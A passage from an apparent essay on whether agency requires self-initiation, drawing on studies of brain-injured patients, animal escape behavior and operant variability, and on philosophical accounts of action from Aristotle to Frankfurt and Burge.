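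His memory scores seem to show the same contrast on a smaller scale. He recalled far fewer words than normal without cues, but fairly close to the normal number with them. A single deficit probably does not explain both his poor recall and his inactivity, because he became more active without recalling more. Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 percent, while his unaided recall fell slightly. By then he was choosing films, shopping regularly and, he reported, dreaming again, but he still had trouble planning anything complicated.

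Riveros and colleagues explain this pattern by the location of the damage. It was worst in the upper part of the basal ganglia, which they link to planning and other cognitive tasks, and it spared most of the lower part, which they link to motivation. They cite two other patients who fit this explanation. One had damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus, a component of the basal ganglia, and a behavioral disorder without cognitive problems. The other had damage to its upper part and had trouble with planning and control, but no loss of self-activation. A third patient complicates the account, because damage to the lower part left him with what looked like severe depression, including guilt and hopelessness, rather than an empty mind.

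A stroke can also cause the condition. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient with damage to the thalamus on both sides and to the right basal ganglia. The patient had lost self-activation and also confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive. Blood flow was low in the basal ganglia and thalamus but normal in the cortex, so the condition may not require the reduced blood flow seen in the front of LD's cortex.

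LD also had mild compulsions to count and check things. Such compulsions often start without a request or an obvious trigger, so patients like LD and the man with the wasp sting may still initiate some behavior, just not the ordinary kind that serves their needs and interests.

### Exploring a waiting room

Most descriptions of lost initiative come from interviews and questionnaires. Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, measured it by filming 14 healthy people and 14 patients with the behavioral form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys parts of the frontal lobes and often causes apathy. They furnished a room like a staff lounge and stocked it with each person's favorite drinks, food, magazines and music. Six cameras recorded what people did in the first seven minutes.

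Patients were inactive for 28 percent of the time on average, compared with 4 percent for healthy people. Most patients went straight to a chair or the sofa and stayed still for more than a minute, which none of the healthy people did. Healthy people mostly explored the room first and then settled into an activity, such as reading. Patients explored less than healthy people in the first two minutes but more in the last three.

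Over the full seven minutes, the two groups did not differ reliably in time spent exploring or in sustained activity. The patients began slightly more activities, 31 compared with 28, and had a drink more often. The differences were mainly a delay and a different order of behavior. Some patients were inactive for long periods, and the share of time spent inactive ranged from zero to 88 percent.

The researchers had also encouraged everyone to explore, so the experiment did not test purely unprompted behavior. A patient who sat down was failing to act on a general invitation. The people who coded the videos usually knew who was a patient, though a second coder who did not know got similar results for a sample of eight people.

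### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

Batrancourt and colleagues thought that the patients' favorite things might provoke the opposite problem, called utilization behavior, but they did not see it. The French neurologist François Lhermitte described this behavior in 1983 in patients with frontal lobe damage, who used objects without being told to. When he put a jug of water and a glass in front of a patient, the patient poured the water and drank it. Patients who already had glasses on might put a second pair on top.

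Some of his patients said they thought he wanted them to use the objects, which was reasonable because he had handed them over without speaking. In 1989, however, Tim Shallice and colleagues described a patient who picked up and used objects that nobody had offered him. They were lying on a table while he was supposed to be doing other tests.

A person with auto-activation deficit does very little until someone asks. People with utilization behavior act without being asked, but the sight of an object is enough to prompt them, and the objects largely determine what they do. Counting unrequested actions would therefore overstate their initiative, because an action can be unrequested without being self-initiated.

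### Whether the loss is of starting, motivation or value

A person might fail to act because the outcome no longer matters to them, because it matters but is not worth the effort, or because they want to act but cannot begin. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, describe people with brain injuries who often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but lack the drive to start. The third reason seems to apply to them.

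LD, by contrast, reported no wishes that he was failing to carry out. His thoughts and feelings seemed to have stopped along with his actions, and his drive and emotions recovered together, so we cannot tell whether he stopped acting because nothing mattered to him or both losses had a common cause. Mr. M, the patient in Scientific American's article, came within seconds of drowning after he stopped swimming. He told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore." He had already started and knew how to continue, so a problem with starting cannot be the whole explanation. The same is true of stung cockroaches that soon stop swimming.

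Experiments on fruit flies also distinguish starting an activity from continuing it. *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking* describes flies with inherited defects in the central complex. Some strains began bouts of activity as often as normal flies but stopped sooner, while others were less likely to start walking.

Batrancourt and colleagues consider several explanations for their patients' inactivity, including a loss of interest in rewards and an inability to turn the value of a reward into action. They note that earlier brain scans of people with auto-activation deficit had shown a disconnection between networks for emotion and networks for planning. Such a disconnection would let a person recognize that something is valuable without this affecting what they do. Providing favorite food and magazines could not distinguish between these explanations, because a patient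 with either problem would sit beside the items without using them.

The clearest evidence that the ability to start actions can be lost on its own comes from monkeys. Batrancourt and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes sharply reduced self-initiated movements but left externally triggered ones completely intact. Experimenters can choose the site of such damage, whereas lack of oxygen had damaged LD's brain in many places.

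A single well-documented patient can show that a person can lose most initiative and keep much of the ability to respond. It takes more patients to show which damaged area is responsible, or how often this happens. Doctors are also more likely to publish a striking contrast than an ordinary mixture of problems. A patient who responds well to a question may still be unable to pursue a goal to the end. According to Palmisano and colleagues, people with these injuries often need further prompts to finish a task they were prompted to begin. This matters for whether they can count as agents when someone else has to prompt them to start.

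A more direct test would offer the same patients large and small rewards, with and without a prompt. If patients no longer valued rewards, the size of the reward should make little difference in either condition. If they had only lost the ability to start on their own, they should still work harder for the larger reward once prompted.

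## What unpredictable behavior is for: theory and contests

Flourens's pigeons would have starved among their food if nobody had fed them, which shows why an animal needs to act but not why its behavior should vary when its surroundings stay the same. Biologists have proposed two advantages of such variation: an opponent cannot exploit behavior it cannot predict, and an animal that tries different things can learn what its actions do. The rival explanation is that nervous systems are noisy and much of the variation is useless.

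### Matching pennies

The simplest model of a contest over prediction is a game called matching pennies. Two players, the matcher and the evader, each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins a penny from the evader if the sides match, and the evader wins a penny from the matcher if they differ. The table gives the evader's gain.

| | Matcher shows heads | Matcher shows tails |
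|---|---|---|
| Evader shows heads | −1 | +1 |
| Evader shows tails | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the evader shows heads with probability *q*. Against a matcher who shows heads, the evader's average gain is −q + (1 − q), or 1 − 2q. Against a matcher who shows tails, it is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. One figure is always the negative of the other, so the matcher can choose a side that makes the evader lose on average unless both are zero, which happens only when *q* is ½. The same reasoning applies to the matcher. When both players show heads half the time at random, neither can gain by changing. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and they call a rule for choosing at random with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

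An evader who shows heads 70 percent of the time loses 0.4 pennies per round to a matcher who always shows heads. Even an evader who shows heads half the time, by strictly alternating, loses every round once the matcher notices the pattern. Random play prevents such losses but only breaks even, so a player who randomizes gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's habits.

The best mixture is uneven if the options differ in value. Suppose a prey animal can flee left or right and always survives if the predator strikes at the wrong side. If the predator guesses correctly, a bush on the left saves the prey half the time, but on the right it always dies. If the prey flees left with probability *q*, it survives a strike to the left with probability 1 − ½q and a strike to the right with probability *q*. These are equal when *q* is ⅔, and the prey then survives two-thirds of attacks wherever the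 predator strikes. If it fled left only half the time, a predator that always struck right would kill it in half the attacks.

This argument supports behavioral variability but not self-initiation, because the prey can wait for the attack and then vary its response. The response need not be truly random, only unpredictable to the opponent.

### A snake that exploits an escape response

When a fish detects a sudden disturbance in the water on one side, it bends into a C shape and darts the other way. According to *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles*, a pair of giant neurons called Mauthner cells controls this "C-start". The cell on the side of the threat contracts the trunk muscles on the opposite side.

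The tentacled snake of Southeast Asia takes advantage of this. It waits in a J shape until a fish swims between its head and body, then twitches its body, which usually startles the fish toward the snake's jaws. Vanderbilt University's *Water snake with a unique angle* (2009) reports Kenneth Catania's finding that the snake aims where the fish's head will be, rather than tracking the fish. National Geographic's *The tentacled snake turns a fish’s defence into a death march* explains that the strike begins before the fish moves and is too fast to correct.

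Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, tested whether snakes have to learn to predict a fish's escape. He fed newborn snakes dead fish by hand, then let them strike at live fish through a sheet of clear plastic. In 100 strikes at fish lying at right angles to the snake's jaws, the snake's twitch set off 88 C-starts, and 74 of those took the fish away from the snake's body. The snakes aimed an average of 5.3 millimeters to the far side of the fish's head, where most of the fish were about to go. When glass replaced the plastic, the fish never reacted, but the snakes still aimed to the far side. They had never caught a live fish, so the prediction must be at least partly innate.

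Brembs uses the tentacled snake to argue that "Predictability can never be an evolutionarily stable strategy". But the fish it hunts are still predictable, and Catania does not expect them to evolve a defense. The snakes are rare, and a fast turn away from the disturbance works well against most other predators. Selection depends on the response's average success against all the predators the fish meet, so a predictable response can persist if few of them exploit it.

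### Cockroaches that vary their escape

Biologists call unpredictable escape "protean", after Proteus, the Greek god who changed shape to elude his pursuers. Neuringer and Jensen (2012), in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, trace the research to a puzzle about why some laboratory rats ran and jumped frantically when someone jangled keys. In 1957 a researcher named Chance noticed that the rats hid instead if the cage contained a small box, so the frantic running was apparently a defense they used when they had nowhere to hide.

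Domenici, Booth and colleagues (2008), in *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories*, used wind to startle five cockroaches 75 to 93 times each. The escape directions clustered around 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees from the wind's source, where 180 degrees is directly away from it. Another 86 cockroaches, each startled once, showed almost the same clusters, so the pattern did not come from pooling animals with different habits.

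The clusters are evidence that cockroaches don't simply aim badly, because errors in sensing the wind's direction would blur the clusters rather than create them. Domenici and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that a cockroach's body can turn only through certain angles, because the turn angles were spread evenly.

A predator that knew the four directions in which cockroaches tend to run could guess better than chance, so Brembs goes too far in concluding that a cockroach's escape direction is unpredictable to a predator. The wind direction would also help, because the cockroaches no longer ran at the smaller angles when the wind came from behind.

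The experiment also did not test whether variable escape helps cockroaches survive. Domenici later worked with Kawabata, Akada and colleagues on *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* (2023), which offers an explanation based on the prey's turn and the point where the predator's attack ends. If two directions give an animal about the same chance of getting away, it may use both even if this does not confuse the predator. In contrast, *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) links unpredictable escape paths in desert rodents to success in evading predators.

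In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) tested this directly with real predators. They trained blue acaras, a predatory fish, to chase artificial prey that a robot moved with magnets. The prey fled when a fish came within 27 centimeters. It fled at the same angle in all 20 trials for some fish, and at an angle that changed randomly between trials for others.

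Fish that could predict the prey's escape angle adjusted their speed before the prey moved, approaching faster if it was going to flee straight ahead of them. Fish that could not predict it approached at an intermediate speed and, at least when the prey fled at a sharp angle, accelerated harder during the chase. Both groups took about the same time to catch the prey. Unpredictability may have made the predators use more energy, but it gave the prey no clear benefit. But the robotic prey varied only its initial direction and then moved in a straight line. People hunting targets on a screen aim less accurately when the targets keep turning abruptly, so zigzagging may work better than varying only the initial direction.

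### Acting before knowing the result

Variation can also help an animal that has no opponent, because the animal must try an action to learn what it does. Brembs describes an experiment with flies tethered to a torque meter, like the flies in the blank drum. Before training, a fly tried to turn left and right about equally often. An infrared beam then heated it whenever it tried to turn left, and it learned to turn right. When Wolf and Heisenberg did this experiment in 1991, the flies still preferred turning right after the heat was permanently turned off.

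The beam came on only after a left turn had begun, so heat could not have triggered the first turn. The preference lasted after the heat had stopped, so it was not a reaction to heat either. The turn is therefore an operant in Skinner's sense, a behavior whose consequence changes how often the fly repeats it. If an outside signal also predicts the heat, flies learn about the signal first and are slower to change their own behavior. Brembs suggests that this keeps their behavior flexible in case conditions change.

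Trial and error needs variation, but not necessarily randomness or self-initiation. Someone who tries a ring of unfamiliar keys in order will find the right one without choosing at random. The variation can also be a reaction to a stimulus. In Edward Thorndike's experiments, a caged cat scrambled about and clawed at the walls until something it did opened the door, and being shut in presumably provoked the scrambling. Self-initiation matters more when nothing provokes the animal. An animal that waited for a cue before trying anything would miss things that give no cue, including food too far away to sense.

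### Pigeons that earn food by varying

If variation is useful, animals might learn to vary their behavior more when they are rewarded for it. Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer tested this in 1985 with pigeons that pecked a left and a right key eight times per trial, so there were 256 (2⁸) possible sequences. As Neuringer and Jensen describe, a pigeon earned food only if its sequence differed from each of its previous 50. Remembering 50 sequences would be very hard, but a bird that chose each key at random would earn food on about 82 percent of trials, or (255/256)⁵⁰, without remembering any.

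The measure of variability, *U*, compares how often each possible response occurs:

U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

Here *n* is the number of possible responses and pᵢ is the proportion of responses that are *i*. *U* is 1 if all responses are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. For single pecks, a pigeon that chose the left key 90 percent of the time would score 0.47. A pigeon that strictly alternated would be predictable, like the alternating evader, but would still score 1, so Page and Neuringer also calculated *U* for pairs and triplets of pecks.

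The pigeons' sequences became highly variable. But withholding food makes animals vary their behavior even when variation is not rewarded, and the pigeons went without food whenever they repeated themselves. Page and Neuringer therefore added a condition in which each bird got food on the same trials as before, whatever it pecked. Variability fell sharply, then rose again when the birds had to vary to earn food. In another experiment, pigeons learned to vary their pecks when the keys were blue and to repeat one sequence when they were red. A stimulus can therefore control whether a pigeon varies its behavior, even if it does not determine which sequence the bird pecks.

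Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, accept these results but doubt that the pigeons learned variability itself. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking a new sequence, then gets none when it repeats that sequence. The sequence becomes less likely, and others become relatively more likely. Repeating this cycle keeps any one sequence from taking over. An observer would see great variability, although food had strengthened only particular sequences.

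Delays can make it easier for animals to vary their behavior, although they usually make learning harder. In one experiment, pigeons had to vary sequences of four pecks to earn food. About 75 percent of their sequences earned food when they had to wait two seconds after each peck, compared with fewer than 32 percent when they could peck freely. Neuringer's explanation is that the wait weakens the bird's memory of its last peck, which makes random choice easier. Both accounts of variability remain possible, because we cannot tell from a record of the pecks whether the bird has a general tendency to vary or many separate habits that keep replacing one another.

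### Rats against a computer that predicts them

Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats play a version of matching pennies. A rat chose between a left and a right port while a computer searched the rat's past choices for patterns and predicted its next choice. The rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so choosing at random would succeed half the time.

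Some rats eventually earned rewards on as many as 60 percent of trials against the weakest of three programs. Random choice could not have achieved this, so these rats must have been exploiting patterns in the program's choices. The second program reacted to smaller biases, and the third combined many weak trends into one prediction. Rats facing the third program chose almost randomly and earned rewards about 48 percent of the time.

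A rat might produce such choices by following a very complicated strategy. To find out whether the rats were still using the results of their choices, Tervo and colleagues changed the rules without any signal, so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. A rat that repeated it perfectly would succeed on 33 percent of choices, and one that chose randomly on about 16 percent. Rats that had played the second program reached about 24 percent by the third session. Rats that had played the third program reached only 14.5 percent, although in the first session they had hit on the sequence by chance about as often as the other rats. They had learned to ignore results, so they did not learn the rewarded sequence.

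The researchers then used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that probably helps an animal model how its surroundings work. This ruined performance on the hidden sequence. It raised the success rate against the second program from 44.5 to 47.6 percent, presumably because the rats' attempts to outguess the program had made them easier to predict. It made no difference against the third program, as one would expect if the rats had already stopped relying on this region.

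The switch depended on input from the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem neurons that release noradrenaline. Tervo and colleagues genetically altered these neurons so that a drug in the anterior cingulate could raise or lower noradrenaline release there. When release was raised, rats that had played the second program failed to learn the hidden sequence. When it was lowered, rats that had played the third program learned the sequence and reached 22 percent. Each of these groups had only five rats, but the effects went in opposite directions, so a side effect of the drug is unlikely to explain them.

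Later work supports part of this account. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, neurons running from the locus coeruleus to the cortex became active when mice switched choices. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024) moved the rewards in a maze. Rats with less noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate kept returning to arms that no longer held rewards, as expected if noradrenaline helps an animal abandon an outdated model. But reducing noradrenaline throughout the brain had the opposite effect, and neither change affected how fast the rats learned. Kabanova and colleagues think they may have altered too few neurons to affect learning.

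### Useful variation or noise

According to Neuringer (2004), most psychologists have treated variability as a sign that they did not know a behavior's causes. Brembs argues instead that variability is "an adaptive trait and not 'noise'". It can be both, because "noise" describes where variation comes from and "adaptive" describes why it persists. In *E. coli*, for example, selection may have favored variation that comes from molecular chance.

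The rats may be similar. Tervo and colleagues did not find the source of the random choices, but it is probably outside the anterior cingulate, since silencing that region left the rats just as variable. One possibility they suggest is that without strong input from the anterior cingulate, the circuit that makes the choice amplifies its own small fluctuations. The brain would then need only a way to stop past experience from overriding this noise, not a special generator of randomness.

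Some of the variability in animal behavior appears to be avoidable. Male zebra finches sing more uniform songs to a female than when alone, so they can reduce at least some of the variation in their solitary songs. But this doesn't show that the variation is useful. Singing precisely may take effort, and a finch may save that effort for when a female is listening.

To show that selection favors variation itself, researchers need to compare variable and consistent animals under the same conditions. The rats got more rewards by being random, but in a game designed to penalize predictable choices. The experiment with robotic prey was closer to a natural contest, and unpredictability had no clear benefit in it. The case for an adaptive function is therefore strongest for the ability to adjust variability, and much weaker for any particular instance of variable behavior.

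### Whether input only modulates behavior

Brembs extends his claim that stimuli merely modulate ongoing activity even to the stretch reflex, in which a muscle contracts when something stretches it. Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues trained rats, monkeys and people to make this reflex larger or smaller, which was possible because its size already varied. Brembs attributes much of that variation to signals from the brain. This is good evidence that a reflex is less fixed than it looks, but the stretch still determines when the muscle contracts.

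The claim fits some escape behavior badly. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (Herberholz and Marquart, 2012) describes giant neurons in crayfish that respond to a sudden touch or water movement. A stimulus strong enough to trigger a single impulse in one of these neurons makes the animal flip its tail and shoot away. When the stimulus is at the rear, the flip begins within 5 to 15 milliseconds and takes much the same form each time.

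Crayfish also have a slower tail-flip that does not use the giant neurons and varies more in timing and direction. When dragonfly larvae attacked young crayfish, the crayfish avoided capture in half of the attacks by using fast flips. Those that were caught then made a series of slower flips, which freed them more than three-quarters of the time. Speed seems to matter most before capture, when a few milliseconds of delay could be fatal, and flexibility may be more useful afterwards.

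The crayfish's nervous system is already active before a fast flip, so a defender of Brembs could say that the stimulus modulates it. But if a stimulus that reliably sets off a particular movement within 15 milliseconds counts as modulation, it is hard to imagine one that would not. The reflex view had the same weakness in Jennings's day. Both views become testable if they are stated as claims about how much of a particular behavior a stimulus explains. A stimulus explains nearly all of the crayfish's fast flip. For an escaping cockroach, it explains why the animal runs and rules out some directions, but several others remain possible.

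## Philosophical arguments on whether agency requires self-initiation

A predator's attack triggers both fast and slow tail-flips in a young crayfish. The slow ones seem more like something the crayfish does, while the fast one is closer to a blink. If that impression is right, a movement can be an action even when an external stimulus triggers it. But an animal might still have to start some of its movements itself to be an agent.

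Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates the question of whether a particular stretch of behavior is an action from the question of whether the system that produced it is an agent. The two are connected, because a system that performs even one action is an agent. Philosophers have mostly asked the first question about healthy adults, whose status as agents is rarely in doubt. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that starting from human intentional action makes simpler forms of agency hard to describe.

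### The agent as the source of its movements

The idea that an agent must initiate its own actions goes back at least to Aristotle, who called animals self-movers. In the *Physics* he denies that a falling stone moves itself, because anything that can make itself move can also make itself stop, and the stone cannot stop its own fall.

Aristotle has to qualify this in Book VIII, where he argues that motion has always existed. An opponent could object that an animal at rest gets up and walks although nothing outside seems to have moved it, so the universe might have begun to move in the same way. Aristotle replies that the animal was never completely at rest. Some part of its body is always moving, and the surroundings may be the cause. Such motions can stir thought or desire, which then sets the whole animal walking. Even a sleeping animal, which perceives nothing, wakes up once it has digested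 its food, and the food came from outside. The headless crickets that walked after defecating are consistent with his reply.

If Aristotle is right, no animal is the first cause of its own walking. If an agent had to be the first link in the chain of causes, there would be no agents, since every animal owes its body and energy to things outside it. Being the "source" of an action must therefore mean something weaker than being its first cause. In Aristotle's account, the surroundings make an animal walk only through its own thought or desire, and the animal can stop. Both conditions can hold for an animal that responds to a stimulus.

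Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) sets a stronger requirement for agency, that an agent settles, at the time it acts, whether its body will move in a certain way. If past events and the laws of nature had fixed long ago that a cat would jump at noon, the cat would have nothing left to settle at noon. She concludes that determinism is false, because animals could not move themselves if it were true, and some plainly do.

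A determinist can answer that the cat settles whether it jumps as long as the jump depends on what the cat wants and perceives, even if those states had causes of their own. We cannot tell from records of behavior which view is right. But even if Steward is right, her requirement differs from self-initiation, because a movement can be prompted without being fixed in advance. A cat that hears a can being opened can still settle whether to get up. Steward's agents need a power to act or refrain, and a person who is asked a question can have that power over the reply.

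Daniel Dennett's example of Martin Luther illustrates the same point. When the authorities demanded that Luther renounce his writings, he reputedly replied, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Few actions seem more fully a person's own than this refusal, even though Luther did not choose the occasion for it.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who traces the evolution of agency in *Free Agents* (2023), attributes agency to all living things. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, he defines it as the capacity "to act in the world, for reasons [of its own]". This definition requires the reasons to be the organism's own, but it doesn't require the organism to act without an external trigger. The article's main example is a hare fleeing from a fox. The fox's appearance triggers both the flight and the goal of escaping. The flight is still the hare's own, because the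 hare is the one that will die if it fails, and it uses what it sees and has learned to decide whether to run, hide or fight.

People in Libet's experiment were in the opposite position, because they chose only when to act. Someone who cares about agency because agents have purposes of their own should therefore find the hare a better example than the person pressing a button "spontaneously".

Some philosophers emphasize self-movement for a different reason. According to the usual causal theory, a person's desire and belief cause a movement, which can seem to leave the person nothing to do. Philosophers call this the problem of disappearing agents. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a dissertation, addresses this problem and defends self-movement on an Aristotelian picture of living things. But the problem concerns how an agent relates to the events inside it, and it arises equally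 for prompted and unprompted actions.

### Regulating an exchange or starting it

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a more exact account of what being a source involves. It presents three conditions as jointly sufficient for agency in its most basic form.

The first condition for agency is individuality. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and some papers form a "workplace" only because somebody groups them. An agent must also have its own norms, which are standards by which its activity can succeed or fail. These must come from the agent's own organization or be standards it has made its own. The law of gravity is not a norm for a planet, because the planet cannot fail to follow it, but a cell can fail to keep itself alive.

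The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, is the one that seems to require initiative. An agent and its surroundings constantly affect each other, and the agent must be the active side. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two accounts of what makes it active. The first is that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and still flies where it wants to go. The second is that changes in the agent come first and statistically predict changes in the interaction. This fails to distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because the two descents are almost the same physical process apart from a split second at the start.

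Their solution is that an agent can change the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during a limited time T

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its surroundings. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. *Q* stands for all the conditions that shape this exchange, and *p* for those that the agent can alter. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid ground. A few muscle movements, which are changes in *S*, alter *p* so drastically that the diver then interacts with air and gravity. The diver caused this change in conditions, even though gravity does nearly everything afterward.

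The equations describe both prompted and unprompted dives. Although the third equation contains *S* but not *E*, the surroundings can change *S* through the first equation. If a friend shouts "Jump!", the shout alters the diver's state, which then alters *p*.

The wording of the condition supports the same conclusion, since the agent must be able to modulate the exchange at certain times, "but not necessarily always", and in extreme cases being able to halt it is enough. This is close to Aristotle's remark about stopping. The model agent in *Defining Agency* is a bacterium following a chemical, and this behavior is partly a response to a stimulus.

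However, Barandiaran and colleagues set a stricter condition elsewhere, writing that an agent "as a whole drives itself" and is not driven to act by the triggering of some local mechanism inside it. That would exclude the crayfish's fast tail-flip, which a single impulse in a giant neuron sets off, but not a hare's flight from a fox.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) later put the condition more strongly in *Transforming Agency*, describing it as being the "origin and sustained source" of the interaction with the environment. If "origin" means whatever opened the exchange, a person who answers the phone fails the condition, because the caller opened it. The 2009 version handles this case better, because the person who answers can still steer the conversation or hang up. It would be strange to count only the caller as an agent.

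### Directing a movement, whatever set it off

Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that movements are actions if the person is guiding them as they happen. Whether the person is guiding them, he wrote, is "not a matter of their antecedents". He was rejecting the usual theory, made influential by Donald Davidson, that an action is identified by what came before it. On that theory, flipping a switch is intentional if the movement was caused by, say, a desire to light the room and a belief that flipping the switch would do so.

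Harry Frankfurt's best-known example of guidance is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver likes the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls, but still guides its movement because he is ready and able to intervene. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci stresses that guidance is therefore a passive kind of control. If controlling a movement were always a further action, defining action in terms of control would be circular.

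Neither Davidson's theory nor Frankfurt's requires self-initiation. For Davidson, a request can produce the desire that causes the action, as when somebody says that it is getting dark and a guest turns on the lamp. For Frankfurt, it does not matter what started the movement.

A problem case that Davidson raised for his own causal theory also shows that an inner origin is not enough for agency. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip fails. His own desire and belief caused the movement, and it achieved what he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci argues that he lacked control. Defenders of the causal theory have tried to repair it by specifying how a desire must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional, so the example does not prove Frankfurt's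 theory correct.

Frankfurt thought that the distinction between doing something and having it happen applies to very simple animals as well as people. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of lecture notes, reconstructs his argument. A spider walking across its web is acting, but a spider that someone carries across it is not. Spiders do not form intentions or deliberate, so intention cannot explain the distinction in spiders. Since the distinction is the same in people, intention cannot explain it in people either.

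The two contrasts may not be the same, and research on spiders may have a use for intentions. Frankfurt's example of a walking spider is useful either way, because it does not depend on why the spider set off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his point, the spider directly controls its leg movements, and they have a purpose for the spider. A spider running toward a struggling fly guides its legs just as it does when it wanders with no fly in the web.

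It is hard to say when guidance belongs to the agent. The structure of a web also guides a spider's steps. A person's pupils usefully widen in dim light, but Frankfurt himself says that some mechanism in the person, not the person, guides this adjustment.

Tyler Burge tried to distinguish action from other behavior in organisms without minds. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he describes primitive agency as functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities". A paramecium, a single-celled organism, is acting when it swims or eats. A person's shivering or sneezing may also be useful and involve the whole body, but it isn't action because it comes from a peripheral system. Burge accepts that the most basic agency may be nothing more than reaction, so behavior can count as action even if it is inflexible or triggered by a stimulus.

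Burge's distinction between actions and other processes is clearest in animals with a central nervous system. A paramecium has none. Its nucleus helps to regulate almost everything the cell does, so if "central" meant "under the control of the nucleus", nearly every process in the cell would be an action. Burge relies on examples because he has no general definition, so his theory is better at supporting the view that reactions can be actions than at identifying which ones are.

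If Frankfurt and Burge are even roughly right, an animal could be an agent without ever doing anything unprompted. As long as the animal guided its movements, they would be actions, and only an agent can perform actions. To resist this conclusion, a defender of self-initiation has to say that guidance belongs to an agent only if the agent could also have started something unprompted.

### What triggers a behavior and what shapes it

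A prompt can explain when a behavior occurs without explaining why that behavior occurs rather than another. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) illustrates the difference with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming that make the cursor follow the mouse are the structuring causes.

Skinner's rat learned to press a lever when a light was on, and its pressing has causes of both kinds. The light explains why the rat presses now. The rat's history of getting food for pressing in the light explains why the light leads to pressing and not to grooming. Saying that the rat presses "because the light came on" is correct but leaves out this history, which is the part of the explanation that concerns the rat's interests.

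Dretske wanted to show how an animal's representations, such as that food is present, can help explain its behavior even though events in its nerves and muscles trigger the movement. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he gave special importance to learning by the individual. A thermostat's structuring cause, which set it up to respond as it does, is whoever wired it to the heater. Evolution similarly built the fish's escape turn through the deaths of other fish. The rat's tendency to press, however, depends on what happened to that rat.

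An agent can also be the source of a behavior in the sense that its own learning shaped the behavior, even if something else determines when it happens. Unprompted actions may have a similar two-part explanation in the accumulator model, which combines random noise with a steady input.

A critic can object that the rat's learning also came from outside, since an experimenter arranged the food. This objection applies Aristotle's worry to the rat's earlier learning. Anyone who thinks it rules out agency in the rat must also rule out agency in people, whose learning depended on parents and teachers they did not choose.

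### Seven cases

The table compares some familiar cases. The entries for the cockroach and the patient summarize the evidence on wasp venom and brain injury.

| Case | Starts unprompted | Varies in constant surroundings | Directs behavior flexibly toward a goal | People usually call it an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Yes | A little | No | No |
| Kitchen timer | Yes, once someone has set it | No | No | No |
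| Geiger counter | No, a particle triggers each click | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | To a limited extent | Disputed |
| Stung cockroach | Hardly ever walks | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Patient with auto-activation deficit | Rarely | Not measured | Yes, when asked | Yes |
| Clerk who acts only on request | Not at work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Starting unprompted is a poor match for the last column. Nobody calls the heart or the timer an agent, though both start unprompted. People do call the patient and the clerk agents, though they seldom or never start unprompted. Variation is also a poor match, because a Geiger counter clicks at irregular intervals even when radiation is steady, and nobody calls it an agent. The third property matches the column much more closely.

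The agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks. People may simply use flexible pursuit of a goal to decide what to call an agent, and then the columns are bound to agree. A defender of self-initiation could also reply that common usage is wrong. But the defender would then need a reason to reclassify the patient that doesn't assume agents start things, since that is the claim in dispute.

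Some of the entries also depend on where the system's boundaries lie. When blood pressure falls, the nervous system makes the heart beat faster, so this apparent correction toward a goal is attributable to the body rather than the heart. Frankfurt's remarks about the pupil suggest that it is not attributable to the person either.

Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent when it follows a chemical in a way that depends on its own metabolism. Fulda considers bacteria too adaptive to be mere machines, but says they lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking agents have.

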